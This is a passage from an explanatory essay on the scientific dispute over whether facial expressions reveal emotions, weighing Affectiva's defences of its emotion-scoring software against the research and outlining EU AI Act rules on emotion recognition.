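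The two sides also set different standards. Ekman counted any agreement reliably above chance as support, while the critics use Haidt and Keltner's band of 70% to 90%. The Burkina Faso result easily meets Ekman's standard but not the critics'. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online essay, argues that both camps can keep claiming victory because any correlation above zero refutes the idea that expressions are pure convention, and any correlation below one refutes a perfect match between faces and emotions. Ekman's standard is too low for software that labels individual faces, because a system can beat chance and still be wrong most of the time.

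### More emotions, and more than the face

Keltner and Cordaro also proposed a broader version of basic-emotion theory. In the 2015 debate they listed 10 negative and 11 positive emotions under active study, and preferred not to call any of them "basic" any more. They argued that people express emotions through the voice, posture, gaze and touch as well as the face, in patterns that unfold over time. Expressing embarrassment, for example, requires a lowered head and averted eyes as well as a controlled smile. People can convey gratitude by touch, but apparently not by any distinct facial expression. Alan Cowen, Keltner and others likewise argued, in a commentary on the review by Barrett and colleagues, that six emotions and the face alone cannot capture how people respond.

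This version fits the evidence better than the old one, but it gives less support to software that analyses only faces. If the theory is right, such software will detect a smile in pride, love and embarrassment but miss much of what distinguishes them.

The largest test of the new approach is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), which Cowen and Keltner wrote with four researchers at Google and *Nature* printed in 2021. English-speaking raters in India labelled the expressions in 186,744 YouTube clips lasting one to three seconds. The researchers trained a neural network on those labels to recognise 16 expressions, such as amusement, pain and triumph. A second network sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 social contexts, including weddings and weight lifting. The researchers then measured how often each expression appeared in each context.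 Because the second network might have used faces to identify the context, they repeated the analysis on another three million videos, taking the context only from titles and descriptions.

Similar expressions turned up in similar contexts around the world. Amusement went with practical jokes, for example, and pain with weight lifting. The overall pattern linking expressions to contexts was 70% preserved across 12 world regions. This does not mean that 70% of smiles reveal happiness. In an article by Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley, Keltner said the result supports Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal.

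Barrett wrote a commentary to accompany the paper. In Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, she called the use of video and context "absolutely a step forward", but objected that all the raters came from one country and had to choose from a list of emotion words. Barrett later added that the raters could see the scene around each face, so their labels may reflect the setting as much as the expression. The researchers had also dropped a third of the labels before the final analysis. Nobody knew what the people in the videos felt, so a scowl labelled as anger might have come from concentration.

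These objections cast more doubt on the names given to the expressions than on the pattern itself. Even if the network's "joy" means "the face people make at weddings", that face must still have recurred in similar settings in many countries. It is harder to establish why the expressions are similar. Ekman went to New Guinea to find people who had not learned expressions from the media, whereas people who post on YouTube are heavily exposed to media and also choose what to upload.

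The study does not measure felt emotion. Cowen told Scientific American that the researchers don't know what anyone is feeling from their facial movements and are "not claiming to infer that". Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said there is "no one-to-one mapping between facial expression and emotion".

Later work by the same group addresses some of the objections. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries imitated faces from photographs and rated the meaning of each expression in their own language. A neural network that ignored context and physical appearance found 28 dimensions of meaning. This removes the dependence on Indian raters, but it still measures what people see in expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*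 (2024) comes closer to measuring feelings. It compared 45,231 videos of people's reactions with the emotions those people reported, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

### The theory of constructed emotion

According to Barrett's alternative, the theory of constructed emotion, the brain's main job is to keep the body's systems in balance. It constantly senses the body's internal state and interprets it using concepts learned from past experience. A pounding heart might be felt as fear on a cliff path and as excitement at a concert. On this view, "anger" is a learned category that covers many different bodily states and actions, so there is no reason to expect them all to share one facial expression.

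The theory easily explains variation, but there is little direct evidence for some parts of it. Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no experiments testing its account of infant development. They also cited a study in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in other languages but not in English. Labelling the categories did not help, although the theory gives emotion words a central role.

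Van Heijst and colleagues suggested that basic-emotion theory explains emotion, an evolved reaction of the body, while Barrett's theory explains feeling, the conscious experience of emotion. This distinction would give Ekman's side a way to explain the weak correlations, because a face could track the bodily reaction while people's reports tracked the feeling. It would also weaken the claim that a face reveals how someone feels.

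Barrett, Atzil and colleagues rejected the proposal in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025). They argued that splitting emotions into physical states and subjective feelings misrepresents the theory, and called the two approaches "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they start from different assumptions and need different methods of testing.

The two camps disagree less about the evidence than about the theory. Barrett and colleagues accepted in 2019 that facial movements carry information, and Keltner accepts that their link to experience is weak and depends on context. They also have common ground on valence, since Gendron reports that Trobrianders and Americans largely agreed on how pleasant or unpleasant spontaneous faces looked, even when they disagreed about the emotion. The camps still disagree about whether a scowl has any emotional meaning of its own. Keltner and Cowen think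 it belongs to a family of evolved signals for anger, which context can alter. Barrett thinks its meaning comes entirely from what accompanies it, including the situation, the rest of the body and the observer's concepts.

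## Affectiva's replies, tested one by one

El Kaliouby does not defend the idea that each facial configuration reveals one emotion. Soon after the 2019 review came out, while still Affectiva's chief executive, she interviewed Barrett about it for the company's podcast. Affectiva promoted the episode as a discussion of Barrett's research and of its own lead in "mapping contextual variability with multiple signals", as if its technology were already solving the problem Barrett had raised.

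El Kaliouby has conceded more than that in interviews. In 2020, in Science Focus' *Rana el Kaliouby on teaching computers to read our emotions*, she said that someone who smiles "may or may not be happy", and that nobody had yet worked out how to get from expression to emotion. In early 2022 she told John Desmond, for *Empathic AI Making Headway; Skeptics Abound*, that as a doctoral student she had avoided the "naive" equation of smiles with happiness. She added that general-purpose emotion recognition is "really hard" to build. By her rough estimate of the engineering involved, a generic product gets 70% of the way, and the rest is work on the specific application. Later that year, in *Rana el Kaliouby*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she agreed with "a lot of Lisa's criticisms" and said that people furrow their brows because they are angry, confused or constipated.

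These concessions are hard to reconcile with parts of the product. El Kaliouby told Fridman that she had not subscribed to basic-emotion theory even during her doctorate, and she told Desmond that "some companies" were taking the simplistic approach. But AFFDEX still scores Ekman's basic emotions, and a furrowed brow raises the anger score whatever its cause.

Affectiva has also defended itself in the blog post *Face Value* and in a paper that calls the criticisms "not relevant" to its technology as market researchers use it. Smart Eye's *The Validity of Facial Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2023) introduces a company podcast in which Graham Page, who runs Affectiva's media analytics business, makes the case. Affectiva mainly argues that it measures expressions rather than inner states, that its analysts know the context, and that its scores predict what viewers go on to do.

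### Expressions, not inner states

El Kaliouby made the first argument most explicitly on the Lex Fridman Podcast in September 2022: "We're not in the business of trying to identify your true emotional internal state." She said the aim was to quantify what shows on the face, which is an important signal even when it does not reflect what the person feels. She was deputy chief executive of Smart Eye by then, which gives the statement some authority, but she made it in an interview and did not refer to any particular score.

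This position predates the controversy. *Emotion-detecting AIs are here*, a New Scientist article, quotes a 1995 paper in which Picard proposed to measure "observable functions" of emotional states rather than the states themselves. On this account, AFFDEX is an automated FACS coder, and the critics have little to object to, because their case against reverse inference does not apply to a program that reports only facial movements, such as a lowered brow.

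In *Face Value*, Affectiva adds that most of its work concerns the 20-odd "building blocks" of expressions, such as smiles and eyebrow raises, rather than the six classic emotions that Barrett disputes, but it gives no breakdown. In the same paragraph, it cites Ekman's research and the 2021 study by Cowen and Keltner as evidence that expressions support generalisations about "emotional & cognitive states". That is a claim about inner states, which the expressions-only argument was supposed to avoid.

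Affectiva's product descriptions make similar claims. Its 2017 guide for software buyers describes valence as a measure of how positive or negative the "recorded person's experience" is. Affectiva also tells these buyers that its emotion predictors calculate "the likelihood of an emotion". In the 2020 interview, el Kaliouby contrasted Affectiva's work with facial recognition, saying the company doesn't care who people are and wants to know "How are you feeling?"

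The marketing had not changed much by January 2025, when Smart Eye's *Welcome to the World of Affectiva Emotion AI* told visitors to a Las Vegas trade show that the software is "designed to detect emotions and cognitive states from the face". It invites them to "make different faces at the screen" while the program captures how they are "emotionally reacting". A visitor who scowls at the camera to test it is probably curious or amused, and the software would have no way to detect that.

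Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, describes the same mismatch between marketing and documentation in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*. He reports that Affectiva claimed to tell customers how their viewers "feel" from video of the face alone, while according to its documentation the algorithm mimics what onlookers, who also don't know the context, would say the face is showing. Gratch opposes calls to ban the technology, and blames how companies market it and how customers use it. He thinks the term "affect recognition" undersells these tools as well as overselling them, because expressions carry useful information even when they have nothing to do with feelings.

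So the argument holds for the scores that describe facial movements, but not for those called joy, anger and sadness. A customer who uses only the facial movement scores can ignore most of the 2019 review. If Affectiva meant el Kaliouby's statement to cover the whole product, it could rename the emotion scores after the facial movements they add up, with little technical work.

Whether a score is named for an expression or an emotion matters under European law. The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, and its examples include happiness, anger and contempt. Detecting an obvious smile or frown does not count unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue does not count either, so a system that only warns drowsy drivers falls outside the definition. The definition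 would probably cover an AFFDEX joy score but not a smile score. Because it depends on a system's purpose, a vendor can't avoid it by admitting that the inference is unreliable. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* quotes the Act's drafters' "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, but legislators have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. Since February 2025, the Act has banned inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical and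 safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that this ban does not protect customers in a shop or callers to a call centre.

| Use of the software in the EU | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting smiles or frowns, with no inference about emotion | Not emotion recognition |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition |
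| Scoring an advertisement's viewers for joy or anger | Viewers must know; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Scoring employees or students for joy or anger | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* finds it unclear whether software counts as emotion recognition under the Act if it detects a smile and a person then infers happiness. This matters a good deal to Affectiva because it describes its advertising research much like this, with software that scores the face and analysts who decide what the score means.

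### Context from analysts, norms and surveys

Affectiva accepts in *Face Value* that a smile can mean happiness or embarrassment, and a frown distress or confusion. But its analysts know which advertisement or scene the viewers were watching, can compare the response with norms from more than 90 markets, and often have survey answers too. If someone grins at the punchline of a funny advertisement, the grin most likely means amusement. This is a good reply to a criticism of inference from facial movements *alone*, and one that Barrett and colleagues allowed for.

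Bayes' rule shows how much the context contributes. Assume that half of amused viewers smile, and that 5% of the others smile for some other reason. Assume also that 10% of viewers are amused during a dull stretch of an advertisement and 60% at a good punchline.

| Share of viewers amused | Chance that a smiling viewer is amused | Chance that an unsmiling viewer is amused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (dull stretch) | 53% | 6% |
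| 60% (punchline) | 94% | 44% |

The same smile is weak evidence of amusement in one scene and strong evidence in the other. At the punchline, a smile still adds information, raising the chance of amusement from 60% to 94%. A straight face there is much less informative, since almost half of the unsmiling viewers are also amused.

In advertising research, facial data mostly adds timing. Analysts who know that a scene is meant to be funny can see how many people smiled and at which second. That is hard to recover from a questionnaire at the end. Questionnaire answers also depend on the wording, as Affectiva fairly points out when it accuses advocates of surveys and brain recordings of a double standard. Averaging over a panel also helps, because one viewer's itch or stray thought has little effect on an average of hundreds of faces. But averaging does not remove a cause shared by most viewers.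 If a scene embarrasses most of the audience, the average will show a clear peak of smiles, and the valence score will rise with it.

But the meaning of a facial movement comes largely from its context. An analyst who sees furrowed brows during a complicated advertisement will call them confusion, and during an offensive one will call them anger. Either may be right, but an analyst who has misjudged the advertisement can't discover the mistake from the facial data. Gratch cites an experiment with competitive games in which the context predicted people's judgments of the other player's emotions better than that player's expressions did. The study of Schatz's actors had a similar result.

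Norms help less with this problem than Affectiva implies. They can show that an advertisement drew more smiles than is usual in Japan or Brazil, which is useful if people in one country smile more readily than in another, but they can't show what the smiles meant. Affectiva also found, from more than 13 million face videos, that similar patterns of response to content appear all over the world, but this doesn't show what the expressions meant either. Surveys can help establish the meaning if they ask viewers what they felt, but then the evidence for the emotion label comes from the viewers' answers rather than their faces.

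People who buy the software as a kit get the scores from Affectiva but none of this help. A psychologist who shows film clips in a laboratory can easily supply the context, but other customers have more trouble. El Kaliouby told Science Focus that a partner company, Brain Power, had placed smart glasses for autistic children in about 400 homes. The glasses used Affectiva's technology and were designed to give a child live feedback on the emotion of the person opposite. The child has no analyst to help, and wears the glasses because reading other people is difficult. El Kaliouby said that the children improved while wearing the glasses, but that nobody yet knew whether the improvement would last without them.

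Affectiva's argument about context holds only partly for cars. El Kaliouby's favourite example, a driver whose eyes keep closing, is convincing, but it concerns sleepiness, not emotion. In the trade-show text, Smart Eye also asks whether the driver is "angry or surprised" and whether the passengers are enjoying the ride. A camera in the cabin may detect that the car is moving but not that a passenger has just read a bad email. Passengers also talk, and Gratch notes that in a single frame a mouth saying "cheese" looks the same as one that is smiling. The argument is strongest for Affectiva's own advertising research and weaker for products that act on a score without anyone interpreting it.

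### Predicting what viewers do

Affectiva's other argument avoids the dispute about feelings. *Face Value* says that Affectiva and its clients have linked the company's facial measurements to sales, memory, motivation and how widely an advertisement spreads. A score that correctly predicts which of two commercials will sell more chocolate is worth paying for, even if the advertiser has no theory of emotion.

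The main study behind this claim is *Predicting ad liking and purchase intent* (2014), by Daniel McDuff, el Kaliouby, Picard and others. They collected over 12,000 webcam recordings of 1,223 people watching 170 advertisements, and used software to code the expressions frame by frame. Their model's area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for predicting whether viewers liked an advertisement and 0.78 for predicting whether it changed their intention to buy.

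That is a strong but narrow result. Gratch, who calls the study an important validation of automatic expression recognition, explains that the researchers gave their models the type of product and the country along with the faces. The models predicted liking best for advertisements meant to be amusing. All the viewers lived in the United States, Britain, Germany or France, and only 17% of the frames showed any expression. So the models can be used to assess a commercial from a panel's faces, but not to determine whether a particular viewer liked it. The outcomes were also survey answers, and people who say they intend to buy something often don't.

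In a smaller study, *Why, When, and How Much to Entertain Consumers in Advertisements?* (2014), Thales Teixeira, Picard and el Kaliouby tracked the smiles of 178 people watching 82 advertisements at home or at work. They found that the intention to buy rose with entertainment up to a point and then fell. McDuff and colleagues also found that peaks of positive expression were more likely to be effective when the brand had appeared just before them. A high joy score averaged over a whole advertisement is therefore a poor guide to whether it will sell the product.

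There is less evidence on actual sales. The Mars project's predictions used a survey as well as facial expressions, so they cannot show what the expressions alone contributed.

Affectiva or its founders were involved in all of this work. Both co-founders co-wrote both 2014 papers, and Gratch says Affectiva supported the larger study. This doesn't make the results wrong, and few outsiders have thousands of recorded viewers to study, but companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. Affectiva also suggests that its opponents have commercial motives. *Face Value* attributes some of the "exaggerated and inaccurate" commentary to competitors, and the introduction to Page's podcast mentions "commercial interests" that sell other biometric methods or traditional research. The charge may well be true of some rivals in market research, though *Face Value* names none. It has no bearing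 on the 2019 review, which relies on published experiments that anyone can check.

Affectiva also cites its customers, who include more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, 70% of the world's largest advertisers and over 600 academic institutions. This shows that people find the software useful or at least convenient. It is weak evidence that the emotion labels are right, because a customer who receives a joy score for an advertisement can rarely tell if it is wrong.

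The best independent support comes from *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*, which recorded 219 people watching commercials. Facial movements predicted how viewers rated the advertisements and brands even after the researchers controlled for the emotions the viewers reported, so facial coding does more than duplicate a questionnaire. The finding gives less support to the emotion labels, because some of the face's value to advertisers seems to come from something other than the emotions people say they felt, although viewers may also have felt emotions they didn't report.

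Affectiva's joy score could predict liking, purchase intent or sales without measuring joy. Viewers might smile because they are happy, because an actor on the screen is smiling, or because they recognise a celebrity, and each of these could be associated with buying the product. To justify the word "joy", researchers would have to show that the score tracks other measures of joy and stays low when people smile for other reasons. They would also have to show that it does this better than the plain smile score that AFFDEX already reports.
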